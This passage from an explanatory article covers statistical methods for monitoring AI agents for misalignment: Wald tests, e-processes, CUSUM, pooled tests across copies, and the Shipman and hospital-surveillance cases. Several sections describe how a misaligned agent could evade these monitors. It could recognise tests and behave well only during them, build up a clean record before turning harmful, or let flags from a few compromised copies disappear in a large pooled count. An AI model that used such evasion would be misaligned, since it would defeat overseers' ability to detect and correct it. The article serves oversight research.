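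The overseer can allow for this doubt in the calculation. Suppose a misaligned agent has an even chance of behaving like the test models, and would otherwise look just like an aligned agent to the monitor. The likelihood ratio for the whole record is then ½L + ½, where L is the ratio estimated from the test models. If the agent does behave like the test models, the overseer needs twice the usual L to shut it down, or about 0.7 nats more evidence, which takes only about 17 extra tasks in the running example.

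The effect on clearance is much larger. The ratio can never fall below ½, however many clean tasks the agent completes, so the odds of alignment can at most double. An agent with a 1% prior probability of misalignment starts at 99 to 1 and can never pass 198 to 1. With w = 1, the overseer needs odds of about 480 to 1 to clear the agent, so evidence from this monitor could never be enough.

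## When nobody knows how a misaligned agent would behave

An overseer can estimate how often a monitor flags aligned agents, because most records come from agents that are probably aligned. The flag rate of a misaligned agent is much harder to estimate. In the running example it is 5%, but a real misaligned agent might raise flags on 2% of its tasks or on 20%, or misbehave in a way that nobody thought to look for. Wald's test requires a specific rate, and if that rate is wrong, a misaligned agent can look safer as it completes more tasks.

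An overseer who doesn't know how a misaligned agent would behave has two options. One is to average the likelihood of the observed behavior over many possible kinds of misalignment. The other is to keep a score whose false-alarm guarantee depends only on how aligned agents behave.

### Averaging over many kinds of misalignment

Suppose the overseer thinks a misaligned agent is equally likely to have a flag rate of 2%, 5% or 20%. They calculate the likelihood ratio of the whole record for each rate and average the three. Because the equal weights match the overseer's beliefs, this average is the correct likelihood ratio for an agent that is misaligned in one of these three ways. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds.

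Averaging delays a shutdown only slightly. The average is always at least a third of the ratio for the true rate, so the overseer loses at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats, of evidence compared with someone who knew the rate. If the true rate is 5%, a misaligned agent takes about 27 tasks to produce that much evidence. Even a list of 1,000 equally weighted possibilities would lose at most 6.9 nats, or about 167 tasks. The overseer can therefore use a long list, but averaging gives no guarantee for a kind of misalignment that isn't on it.

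*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces this "method of mixtures" to the mathematician Jean Ville in 1939. It also describes an alternative, which is to estimate the unknown rate from the results so far and use the estimate for the next task. The estimate needs some smoothing because after 30 clean tasks, the simplest estimate of the flag rate is zero, which treats a flag as impossible under H1. The next flag would then multiply the likelihood ratio by zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

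### Betting against the aligned hypothesis

The overseer can start with one unit of play money and bet before every task that the agent is not aligned. If the agent is aligned, the bets must return, on average, no more than the overseer staked. The more money the overseer makes, the stronger the evidence that the agent is not aligned.

In the running example, a bet on a flag rate of 5% multiplies the money by 5 after a flag and by 0.95/0.99 after a clean task. For an aligned agent, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. Wald's test uses the same factors, and any fair bet that makes money on flags corresponds to some assumed flag rate above 1%. But the bet stays fair even if no misaligned agent has that rate.

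The tasks don't have to be independent either, as long as an aligned agent's chance of a flag on the next task is never above 1%, whatever has happened before. An aligned agent whose flags come in clusters would break this condition, since its chance of a flag might be 40% on the task right after a flagged one.

The overseer's money is an example of an e-process, a running score that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the aligned hypothesis when the overseer stops. This bound must hold whatever rule the overseer uses to decide when to stop. If the overseer has several descriptions of how an aligned agent might behave, it must hold for each of them.

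Ville's inequality limits how often such a score can reach a high value by chance. If the agent is aligned, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof takes four steps:

1. Pick a number of tasks, n. The overseer stops when the score first reaches 1/α or, if it never does, after task n.
2. By the definition of an e-process, the expected score at that moment is at most 1.
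3. The score is never negative, so the runs that reached 1/α contribute at least 1/α times their probability to this expected value.
4. Their probability is therefore at most α. Since this is true for every n, the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α too.

For example, with α = 1%, the overseer shuts the agent down when the score reaches 100. If 2% of aligned agents reached 100, their scores alone would bring the average to 2, which is impossible.

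The inequality covers the whole history of the score, so it still holds if the overseer checks after every task or once a week, extends the watch, or changes the bet halfway through, as long as they choose each bet before seeing its result. Conventional significance tests don't allow this flexibility. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that a researcher who keeps recalculating a p-value and stops when it falls below 5% is typically certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

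The limit of 1/α is somewhat stricter than necessary. In the running example, an overseer who bets on 5% and stops at 100 would shut down about 0.5% of aligned agents in the first 200 tasks, although the limit allows for 1%. Part of this gap comes from overshoot, and part comes from the money left in bets against aligned agents that are still running when the watch ends. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives an exact formula for the gap. An overseer who has a fixed horizon and can calculate both parts for aligned agents can use a limit below 1/α and catch misaligned agents sooner.

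### What a wrong bet costs

The agent in the earlier example of Wald's test raised flags on tasks 20, 35, 41 and 48. The table shows the overseer's money after each flag for three bets and for an equal split between them.

| Flag on task | Bet on 2% | Bet on 5% | Bet on 20% | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 35 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 0.35 | 3.2 |
| 41 | 5.4 | 26 | 2.4 | 11 |
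| 48 | 10 | 102 | 14 | 42 |

With α = 1%, only the overseer who bet on 5% has enough evidence to shut down the agent after the fourth flag. The bet on 2% gains too little from each flag. The bet on 20% gains a lot from each flag but loses 19% of the money on every clean task.

The next table gives the average number of tasks before the score reaches 100, for different values of the misaligned agent's true flag rate. The figures leave out overshoot, which matters most in the last column.

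| Bet | True rate 2% | True rate 5% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,177 | 184 | 35 |
| 5% | may never happen | 112 | 16 |
| 20% | may never happen | may never happen | 11 |
| Equal split | at most 1,457 | at most 138 | at most 13 |

If the true rate is 5%, betting on 2% lets the agent carry out 72 extra tasks. Betting on 20% is worse. The money shrinks on average, and the overseer would catch at most about 44% of such agents, however long they watched. In every column, splitting the money takes at most 24% longer than the right bet.

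Simulations in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* give a similar result for a two-sided Wald test. The test compares a fair coin with one that lands heads 60% of the time. If the coin does land heads 60% of the time, the test needs an average of 139 tosses. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the test needs an average of 235 tosses and detects the bias only about half the time.

### What existing tests take as the null hypothesis

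Researchers have applied betting scores to AI models and simulated agents. In each case, they replaced "the agent is aligned" with a null hypothesis that is easier to test.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of whether a model still behaves as it did when someone last approved it. The test sends the same prompts to the approved model and the current one, and a program scores each answer between 0 and 1 for some behavior, such as toxicity. A neural network learns from past answers how to bet on the difference between the scores of the two models' next answers. The null hypothesis is that the two models' score distributions differ by at most a tolerance ε, which the tester chooses.

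Researchers removed the safety training from three open models and ran the test with α = 5% and no tolerance. The test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3 within 2,000 prompts. When the model had not changed, the false alarm rate stayed below 4%. They also trained Llama 3 on tasks unrelated to safety, and with a small tolerance the test always detected the resulting changes in toxicity.

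One drawback for an overseer is that an agent already misaligned when it was approved satisfies this null hypothesis as long as its behavior doesn't change. Another is that someone has to choose which behavior to score, and Richter and colleagues say the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which may never appear under ordinary prompts.

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly play a game with one another. Its first null hypothesis is that the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could expect to gain by changing only its own strategy. After each round, the test compares an agent's payoff with what each other action would have earned, and its bets against the null hypothesis make money if some other action keeps doing better. Nash equilibrium is a poor stand-in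 for alignment, because agents that collude against their overseer may be in equilibrium, while an agent that gives up some of its own payoff to follow instructions would trigger the alarm.

Their second null hypothesis is that the agents follow a stated policy, which gives the probability of every action in every situation. This is closer to what an overseer wants, if somebody can write the policy down. In a simulated soccer game, the time to detect a deviation grew with the inverse square of its size, so a deviation half as large took four times as long to detect. The same pattern is why slow harm does more damage before shutdown. In a second simulation, a monitor that wasn't given the size of the deviation averaged over several possible sizes, and its detection time followed the same inverse-square rule.

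The equilibrium test of Gauthier and colleagues ignores deviations with gains below a minimum η, because a test for arbitrarily small gains might never reliably reject the null hypothesis. Small gains also take a long time to detect. For a gain of about 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an alarm threshold of 20, their formula gives an upper bound of about 90,000 rounds on the average detection time, although the actual time may be much shorter.

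An overseer who wants to clear an agent needs evidence in the other direction. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, consider an auditor who chooses each test case in the light of earlier results. They keep two scores with two null hypotheses:

- The model's null hypothesis is that the system has no failure mode. A failure mode is a group of cases, making up at least 5% of the total in their experiments, on which the system's average performance falls below a set standard.
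- The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's own strategy will have found a failure mode by the time it has used a budget of m cases. Rejecting this means that the system has passed the audit.

The auditor can reject the model's null hypothesis at any time. However, Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully pass the system before case m. Before then, a test with at most an α chance of mistakenly passing a system also has at most an α chance of passing one that deserves to pass. Early good results can't rule out a failure because the auditor might still change strategy and find one.

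Even a pass after case m shows only that this auditor found nothing. It is evidence that no failure mode exists only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any that did. One experiment used a simulated system with a built-in weakness in chemistry questions. An auditor who knew where to look could expose it in as few as 15 to 25 cases, while auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed the system.

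In a second experiment, a language model extracted facts about patients' lives, such as whether they had stable housing, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned to focus on the ones with low agreement. The model's mistakes were ordinary ones, and it had no way to respond to the audit.

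### When the agent recognises a test

A misaligned agent may be able to tell a test from real work and behave well during the test. If it always does so, the aligned and misaligned hypotheses predict the same test results. Every result then has a likelihood ratio of 1, D1 is zero, and a clean record is no evidence of alignment.

A misaligned agent that recognises only some of its tests is also harder to detect. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of tests of an aligned agent and 5% of the tests that a misaligned agent doesn't recognise. When the misaligned agent recognises a test, the chance of a flag falls to 1%. The table assumes that recognising one test is independent of recognising the others, and it starts from a 1% prior probability that the agent is misaligned.

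| Share of tests recognised | Flag rate in tests if misaligned | Tests needed for one nat, on average | Probability of misalignment after 100 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 24 | 0.016% |
| 50% | 3% | 76 | 0.13% |
| 80% | 1.8% | 383 | 0.45% |
| 95% | 1.2% | about 5,300 | 0.82% |
| All | 1% | never | 1% |

An overseer who ignored the possibility that the agent recognises tests would think that 100 clean tests had made misalignment about 60 times less likely. If the agent recognises 80% of tests, the clean results make misalignment less likely by a factor of only a little more than two.

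The table overstates the evidence from passed tests if recognition depends on the agent rather than on the test. Suppose that 80% of misaligned agents recognise every test and the rest recognise none. Then the likelihood ratio never falls below 0.8, so the probability of misalignment never falls below about 0.8%, however many tests the agent passes.

Recognition also changes which test to run next. In the earlier comparison, an isolated test gave about five times as much evidence as live work per unit of harm by a misaligned agent. If the agent recognises 80% of isolated tests, they provide so much less evidence that live work gives several times as much per unit of harm, although the agent does its harm during live work.

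Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well current models can tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. They gave 12 models a collection of 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each record came from. They chose the questions separately for each model, because a set that worked well for one could work badly for another.

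Given one random record of each kind, the models would rank the test record as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did better than the older ones, so models released since then may do better still.

The share of tests that an agent would recognise differs from these percentages, because it depends on how often the agent is willing to mistake real work for a test. If a model's ratings of how much each record looks like a test followed bell curves of equal width for tests and real work, a score of 89% would let it recognise about 54% of tests while mistaking 5% of real work for tests, or about 81% while mistaking 20%. A misaligned agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would also behave well during the real work it mistook for tests.

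Li and colleagues treat how well a model recognises a test when asked directly as an upper limit on its awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The real-use records came from public collections and may differ from what a particular company's agents handle. The style of the model that wrote a record also affected the results, and records written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge. Above all, the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

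Recognising a test can also make an aligned agent look worse. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it realises that its actions have no consequences. A flag in an obviously artificial test is therefore weaker evidence of misalignment than a flag in real work.

### Worst-case likelihood ratios

An overseer who doesn't trust any set of weights can use the least favorable likelihood ratio instead of the average. To clear an agent, they list the kinds of misalignment they want to rule out, calculate a likelihood ratio for each, and use the highest, which is the ratio for the kind that best explains the record.

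If the overseer clears the agent only when the highest ratio falls to β or below, the probability of clearing a misaligned agent is at most β for every kind of misalignment on the list. This follows from Ville's inequality with the two hypotheses swapped, because all the other ratios are also at or below β at that point, and the inverse of each ratio is an e-process if the agent is misaligned in that particular way.

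This guarantee requires observing the agent for longer. With β = 5%, it takes 73 clean tasks in a row to rule out a flag rate of 5%, and about 295 if the list also includes a flag rate of 2%. If the list includes an agent that recognises every test and behaves well in it, the highest ratio never falls below 1, so no number of clean tests can clear the agent. This is reasonable, because the tests contain no information about such an agent.

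For shutdown, the cautious choice is the bet with the fastest worst-case growth across the listed kinds of misalignment. In the earlier table this is the bet on 2%, which eventually catches all three kinds of agent but takes 184 tasks on average to catch one with a 5% flag rate. In the games Gauthier and colleagues study, the best worst-case bet is likewise the one suited to the smallest gain the tester wants to detect. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* calls this objective "rather pessimistic", because a bet designed for the hardest case doesn't adapt to easier ones. Splitting the money between bets usually seems better for shutdown, since it is never much slower than the right bet. The worst-case ratio is easier to justify for clearance, because an average can fall to a reassuring level while one kind of misalignment still explains the record well.

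### What a test can guarantee without a model of misalignment

Supporters of e-processes and supporters of Bayesian decision rules disagree about how much an overseer should rely on a guarantee that covers only false shutdowns.

The case for e-processes is that people who disagree about how a misaligned agent would behave can still agree on the guarantee. A developer may expect a misaligned agent to raise many flags, and a regulator may expect very few. They can bet differently or split their money between the two bets, and either way they will shut down at most a fraction α of aligned agents. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* argues that Bayesian methods may satisfy the person who chose the prior but not convince others. Ramdas and colleagues go further and treat the score as evidence in its own right, which needs no threshold.

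The guarantee still depends on a model of aligned behavior. If an update or a new kind of work raises an aligned agent's flag rate from 1% to 2%, the bets are no longer fair and the limit of α no longer holds. But an overseer can check this model against plenty of records, as *E-valuator* does with successful runs.

No test can limit missed detections in the same way. Ram and Ramdas showed that a test that stops at most 1% of aligned agents will miss at least 99% of misaligned agents whose records look the same. A small difference in flag rates helps little. If the rates are 1% and 1.1%, the two agents' results on any one task can differ with a probability of only 0.1%. Over 100 tasks, that adds at most 10 percentage points, so the test would catch at most 11% of the misaligned agents, whatever the overseer bets on.

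Like tests of power one, the e-process tests that Ramdas and colleagues describe never accept the null hypothesis, so an overseer can't use them to clear an agent. To clear one with a known risk of error, the overseer has to specify which kinds of misalignment they are ruling out.

A Bayesian would object that an overseer with no estimate of D1 and h has no basis for choosing α, because the threshold F × D1/h depends on both, and both describe a misaligned agent. The overseer also can't read a score of 100 as the odds of misalignment unless the bets reflect what the overseer believes.

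A Bayesian overseer can include in the prior the chance that a misaligned agent would look aligned to the monitor, as in the earlier example. With the same 1% prior and losses, no number of clean tests could clear an agent if more than about a fifth of misaligned agents would look aligned in every test.

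## Watching many agents over long periods

The tests described so far assume that an agent is either aligned or misaligned from its first task and stays that way. But an agent's behavior may change over months of work. Its developer may update the model, a customer may rewrite its instructions, an attacker may plant text in the files it reads, or a misaligned agent may behave well until it finds an opportunity to cause harm. An overseer may also have thousands of agents to watch, so false alarms can happen regularly even if they are very unlikely for any one agent.

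### How a good record hides a change

Suppose an agent in the running example is aligned for its first 1,000 tasks and raises the expected ten flags. The flags add 16.1 nats and the 990 clean tasks subtract 40.8, so the total is −24.7. The agent then turns harmful and raises flags on 5% of its tasks. The total now rises by 0.0413 nats per task on average, so it takes about 709 tasks to reach Wald's upper boundary of 4.55, compared with about 110 if it had started from zero. With h = 1, the agent's good record lets it do about 600 extra units of harm.

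This calculation assumes that the overseer never clears the agent. With Wald's lower boundary, the overseer would probably have stopped watching after about a hundred tasks and missed the change.

A total of −24.7 nats means that the record is about 55 billion times as probable if the agent is aligned as if it is misaligned. That is correct for an agent whose nature never changes, but it gives almost no information about whether the agent changed yesterday. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) warn hospital regulators about the same problem in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, writing that charts that "build up credit" lose sensitivity to recent changes in performance.

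### Never letting the total fall below zero

The British statistician E. S. Page published a simple remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM procedure. The overseer adds up the evidence as before but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + nats from task n)

The overseer raises an alarm when W reaches a chosen level b. W cannot fall below zero, so a long record of good behavior does not offset later evidence of misalignment. W measures the evidence for misalignment in whichever recent stretch of tasks looks worst, so the overseer is in effect guessing when the agent changed and testing only the tasks since then.

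An older method, the Shewhart chart, uses only the latest observation. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes the resulting loss of information, which is worst when the change is small. In the running example, the chart would have to raise an alarm at every flag or at none.

With b = 4.55, the CUSUM takes about 102 tasks on average to detect a change in the running example if the total is at zero when the change happens. It takes fewer tasks if recent flags have raised the total.

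The drawback is that a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. In a one-sided SPRT, an aligned agent's total tends to drift away from the boundary, so its lifetime risk of a false shutdown stays below a fixed limit. The CUSUM keeps resetting the total to zero, so an unlucky run of flags will eventually take it to b. Statisticians therefore describe a CUSUM by its average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives a lower bound of e^b for this average. With b = 4.55, the bound is only 95 tasks, but the true average in the running example is about 6,500.

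If the flag rates before and after the change are known and the tasks are independent, no other procedure with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay. The worst case is taken over every possible time of the change and every possible set of results before it. For long run lengths, the shortest possible delay is about the logarithm of the run length, divided by D1. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only about 56 tasks to the delay.

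### How often to accept a false alarm

Suppose an aligned agent has a chance ρ of turning harmful on each task, and the overseer replaces the agent after every alarm. Raising b by a little makes false alarms rarer and detection slower, and the two effects balance when the average run length is

F × D1 / (h × ρ)

This calculation extends the shutdown threshold derived earlier, and no published work on AI agents appears to include it. If an aligned agent turns harmful once every 10,000 tasks on average (ρ = 1/10,000), the best run length in the running example is about 413,000 tasks. That gives about one false alarm for every 41 real changes, which matches the earlier threshold of 41 to 1.

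| Alarm level b | Average tasks before a false alarm | Average tasks to detect a change | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.55 | 6,500 | 102 | 0.163 |
| 6.91 | 70,000 | 159 | 0.030 |
| 8.66 | 413,000 | 201 | 0.023 |

An overseer who relied on the guarantee of e^b would need b = 12.9 for the same run length and would take about 300 tasks to detect a change. Estimating the run length by simulation, as Halme and Koivunen suggest, is better.

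The harm may also grow unnoticed, for instance if the agent keeps acquiring permissions. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of the CUSUM for a loss that grows by a factor of β with each observation of delay. It adds ln β to the total at every step. If the harm grows by 1% per task, each task adds about 0.01 extra nats, so the total reaches the alarm level sooner and false alarms become more common.

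### Shiryaev's Bayesian rule

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev treated the moment of change as random and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. In the overseer's terms, his loss is

F × P(alarm before the change) + h × E[tasks between the change and the alarm]

Delay does harm only after the change, just as only a misaligned agent does harm in the earlier derivation. If the chance of a change is the same on every task, the best rule is to stop when the probability that the change has happened reaches a fixed level.

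The overseer updates this probability in two steps. Before each task, the overseer raises the odds of misalignment from o to (o + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance that the agent has just changed. After the task, the overseer multiplies the odds by 5 for a flag or by 0.96 for a clean result. With ρ at 1 in 10,000, clean results alone cannot push the odds below about 1 to 420, because the increase before each task eventually cancels the decrease after it. A single flag then raises the odds to about 1 to 80, however long the clean run was.

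When changes are rare, the threshold is again roughly F × D1/h, for the same reason as before. The exact best threshold is somewhat lower, because stopping an agent while it is still aligned also prevents the harm it would have done after becoming misaligned.

If F consists only of the useful work the agent would have done before it turned harmful, a false alarm shortly before the change loses very little. Halme and Koivunen report that, under some conditions, raising an alarm when the probability of a change reaches a threshold is still the best rule when the loss from an early alarm is proportional to how early it comes.

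Halme and Koivunen compared the methods by simulating a small shift in the mean of normally distributed data, with thresholds that gave every method an average run length of 1,000. The CUSUM had the shortest delay when the shift came at the very start, the worst case for every method, but Shiryaev's rule was faster when the shift came later. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, the limit of Shiryaev's rule as ρ approaches zero, did about as well and doesn't require the overseer to estimate ρ.

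### When normal behavior is hard to pin down

Using any of these methods requires knowing how the agent behaves before the change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that the classic procedures are impractical for the outputs of generative AI because they often require the distribution of outputs before the change to be known or to have a simple form. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for deployed agents that learn or drift.

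*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a CUSUM on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Within 33 turns, the CUSUM detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. An alternative rule detected 11 and 16, respectively, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without scheduled drift. In ordinary conversations, performance began to decline at the first turn, before the monitor could record normal performance. These were declines in reasoning, not misalignment, but an overseer would have the same difficulty with an agent that started to change immediately.

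A wrong estimate of the flag rate after the change harms a CUSUM less than an SPRT. If a changed agent raises flags on 2% of its tasks instead of the expected 5%, an SPRT would probably never catch it, as in the earlier example of slow harm. The CUSUM keeps restarting from zero, so a chance cluster of flags will eventually trigger an alarm. With b = 4.55, this takes about 710 tasks on average. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that earlier work claimed an infinite delay here, and identifies a step in the proof that mishandles the restarts.

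### Thirty thousand tests at once

An overseer who runs a separate test on each of 30,000 aligned agents, with a false-shutdown rate of 1% per test, will shut down about 300 of them. If 1% of the 30,000 agents are instead misaligned, and the tests miss 5% of those, the overseer will shut down about 285 misaligned agents and 297 aligned ones.

One response is to make each test stricter. To keep the chance of any false shutdown among the 30,000 agents below 1%, the overseer could use 1% divided by 30,000 as α for each agent. The table compares this with the threshold rule, assuming that each agent's nature is fixed, that the overseer never clears an agent, and that F = 1,000 for each agent.

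| Rule | α for each agent | Aligned agents shut down | Harm by misaligned agents | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests at 1% | 1% | 297 | 33,000 | 330,000 |
| Odds of 41 to 1 | 0.024% | 7 | 60,000 | 68,000 |
| At most a 1% chance of any mistake | 0.00003% | almost none | 108,000 | 108,000 |

The threshold of 41 to 1 does not depend on the number of agents. If losses add up across agents, the best rule for one agent is also the best rule for each of 30,000. The prior already accounts for most of them being aligned. Avoiding every mistaken shutdown would spare the overseer about 7,000 units of loss but allow another 48,000 units of harm.

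An overseer who doesn't trust the prior may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of shutdowns that are mistakes. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that a change detection procedure with a finite average run length can't guarantee such a limit. The procedure will eventually raise a false alarm even when no agent ever changes. If the overseer stops and reports then, every discovery is false, so the worst-case rate is 100%, even if the first false alarm takes 10,000 observations instead of 1,000.

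They propose dividing the error rate by the expected length of the watch, a measure they call "error over patience". If the watch averages 1,000 tasks per agent, an overseer who wants a false discovery rate of at most 10% would limit this measure to 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001. Their procedure keeps a score for each agent. While the agent is aligned, its score can grow on average no faster than the number of tasks. To report a single agent out of 30,000, the score must reach 300 million, or 19.5 nats. If 300 agents have high scores at once, a score of 1 million each, or 13.8 nats, is enough. The procedure requires much more evidence than the threshold rule because its guarantee holds no matter when an agent changes or how the overseer decides when to report. The guarantee also allows the agents' results to depend on one another, as long as each score remains valid when the overseer can see all the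 others.

Reviewers may be able to read only one record at a time. For this case, Halme and Koivunen describe a rule that is close to optimal when evidence requirements are high. The reviewer follows an agent until its CUSUM returns to zero or reaches the alarm level, then moves on to the next agent. In the running example, a reviewer who first reads a clean task moves on at once. After a flag, the reviewer stays until about 39 clean tasks have cancelled it or more flags have set off the alarm.

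### Pooling evidence across copies

The 30,000 agents may all be copies of one model. If the model is misaligned, all of them are, and the overseer can add up their evidence in a single test. Suppose every copy does one task per round. With n copies, a round does n times as much harm and provides n times as much information, so the threshold becomes

F × (n × D1) / (n × h) = F × D1 / h

The number of copies cancels out, so only F, the loss from withdrawing an aligned model, changes. If losing one copy loses 1,000 units, withdrawing all 30,000 loses 30 million, and the threshold rises from 41:1 to about 1.2 million:1. Reaching it from a 1% prior requires 18.6 nats of evidence, or about 451 tasks across all the copies combined. Even if the overseer sees no results until every copy has completed a task, a misaligned model does only 30,000 units of harm. Testing each copy separately would take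 about 201 tasks per copy and allow 6 million units of harm.

Pooling works so well here because the expected total number of flags differs greatly between the two hypotheses. In one round, 30,000 aligned copies raise about 300 flags and 30,000 misaligned copies raise about 1,500. Chance typically shifts either total by only a few dozen flags.

### When pooling misleads

A pooled test can make a false conclusion look almost certain. Suppose the model is aligned, but a change to the software its copies work with makes the monitor flag 3% of their tasks. The copies raise about 900 flags in one round, which the pooled test converts into 248 nats of evidence for misalignment, enough to overwhelm any reasonable prior. Neither hypothesis in the test describes what happened, but a 3% flag rate is closer to the rate assumed for misaligned agents than to the rate assumed for aligned ones.

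The overseer can add a third hypothesis, that something outside the model has raised the flag rate to 3%. This would explain the 900 flags far better than a misaligned model with a 5% rate. But a misaligned model might also have a 3% rate, so the number of flags can't distinguish between these two explanations. The overseer has to compare groups of copies. If the flags come mostly from copies that share a prompt, a customer or a tool, that shared element is the more likely cause. The overseer can also run a different model in the same environment and compare its flag rate.

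Copies can also make the same mistake for the same reason. *Many Steps into One* notes that language models' errors are correlated. A thousand copies that misread the same instruction therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand independent observations.

Pooling can also hide a problem. If a malicious prompt turns 300 of the 30,000 copies harmful, the expected number of flags in a round rises only from 300 to 312, well within chance variation. The overseer would need to know which copies were affected to pool only those, and there are too many possible groups to test each one. A simpler method, SUM-CuSum, runs a separate CUSUM for each copy and adds up the totals, and it also works when copies change at different times.

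Other methods give less weight to copies with little evidence, so that noise from the unaffected majority doesn't hide a few strong signals. Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 simulated data streams and found that methods of this kind were fastest when the change affected one stream, but lost their advantage as it affected more. An overseer who fears both a bad model and a bad prompt could run a pooled test and separate tests side by side, but this would cause more false alarms unless the alarm level for each test were raised.

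### Harold Shipman's patients

Statisticians have used these tests on doctors and hospitals for more than twenty years. The best-known case is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered over 200 of his patients before police arrested him in 1998.

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a version of Wald's test to past deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. The test adjusts for each patient's risk of dying, so that a doctor doesn't look worse just for having older patients. With what the paper calls "reasonable boundaries", the alarm would have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and on which death rate the researchers took as normal. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) puts the earlier date at the end of 1985, just before Shipman killed the 65th of his 215 confirmed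 and 45 probable victims. It describes the alarm threshold as a compromise between falsely accusing a normal doctor and missing one whose patients die at, say, twice the expected rate.

The twelve-year gap between the two dates shows how much the timing of an alarm depends on H0. An overseer who compares an agent with the wrong baseline could lose far more time than any refinement of the test could save. The 1985 alarm was also theoretical, because nobody collected death rates for individual family doctors.

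Testing an alarm only on a known murderer doesn't show how many innocent doctors would also set it off. A team at Imperial College London examined this for the public inquiry into Shipman's crimes, using data on 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. According to Spiegelhalter and Best, 12 of the doctors, including Shipman, crossed a CUSUM threshold of 3. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

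A doctor flagged by the test therefore had about a 1 in 12 chance of being a murderer. If the test flagged the same proportion of innocent doctors among the 27,000 or more in England and Wales, it would flag almost 300 of them. These false alarms came mainly from real differences in death rates rather than from chance. The rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors even after adjustment for patients' ages, and the data contained little else about the patients. The test correctly detected unusual death rates but couldn't show why they were unusual. A stricter threshold gives limited protection, because evidence of a high death rate will keep accumulating for a doctor with many care-home patients.

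Witness evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into deaths at an English hospital, includes an estimate that the signal would have come about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about Shipman. According to the same evidence, the signal alone would have identified him as an outlier, not as a murderer, but an investigation would then have found no innocent explanation.

### Hospital alarms and the time spent explaining them

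From 2007, England's healthcare regulator ran CUSUMs on hospital deaths. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues describe about 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 hospital organisations. That is potentially around 200,000 charts at once, although the regulator merged some of the smaller groups. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter.

The regulator checked each alert for errors in the data and for differences between patients before contacting the hospital. It followed up 42 of the 85 alerts from August 2007 to July 2008. In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts it handled led to an improvement plan. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* describes a 2015 alert after which Northern Devon Healthcare reviewed all the deaths involved and judged none preventable, but found care that could have been better and problems in how it had recorded cases.

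Looking for innocent explanations can also take too long. From mid-2007, death rates at the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran Stafford Hospital, set off alerts for several kinds of patient. The trust repeatedly blamed the way it coded its records, and the regulator didn't begin a full investigation until March 2008. The investigation found sustained excess deaths and many organisational failures. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* credits the alerts with a critical part in triggering that investigation. Each further alert should have made a harmless coding error less plausible, unless the same error could explain them all.

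### Seven tests of one transplant programme

St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in September 2000 because staff feared that more patients were dying than before. Newspapers reported that eight of the last ten had died. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, applied seven tests to all 371 transplants since 1986. Of these patients, 79 (21%) had died within 30 days. The researchers used a benchmark of 15%.

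| Test | First signal, at operation | High death rate at the end? | Chance of a false alarm during the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average death rate above 15% | 16 | yes | 17% |
| Average death rate above 20% | 19 | no | 28% |
| Eight deaths in ten operations | 230 | no | 0.2% |
| Five deaths in a row | 230 | no | 2.3% |
| SPRT, 15% against 20% | 56 | yes | 5% |
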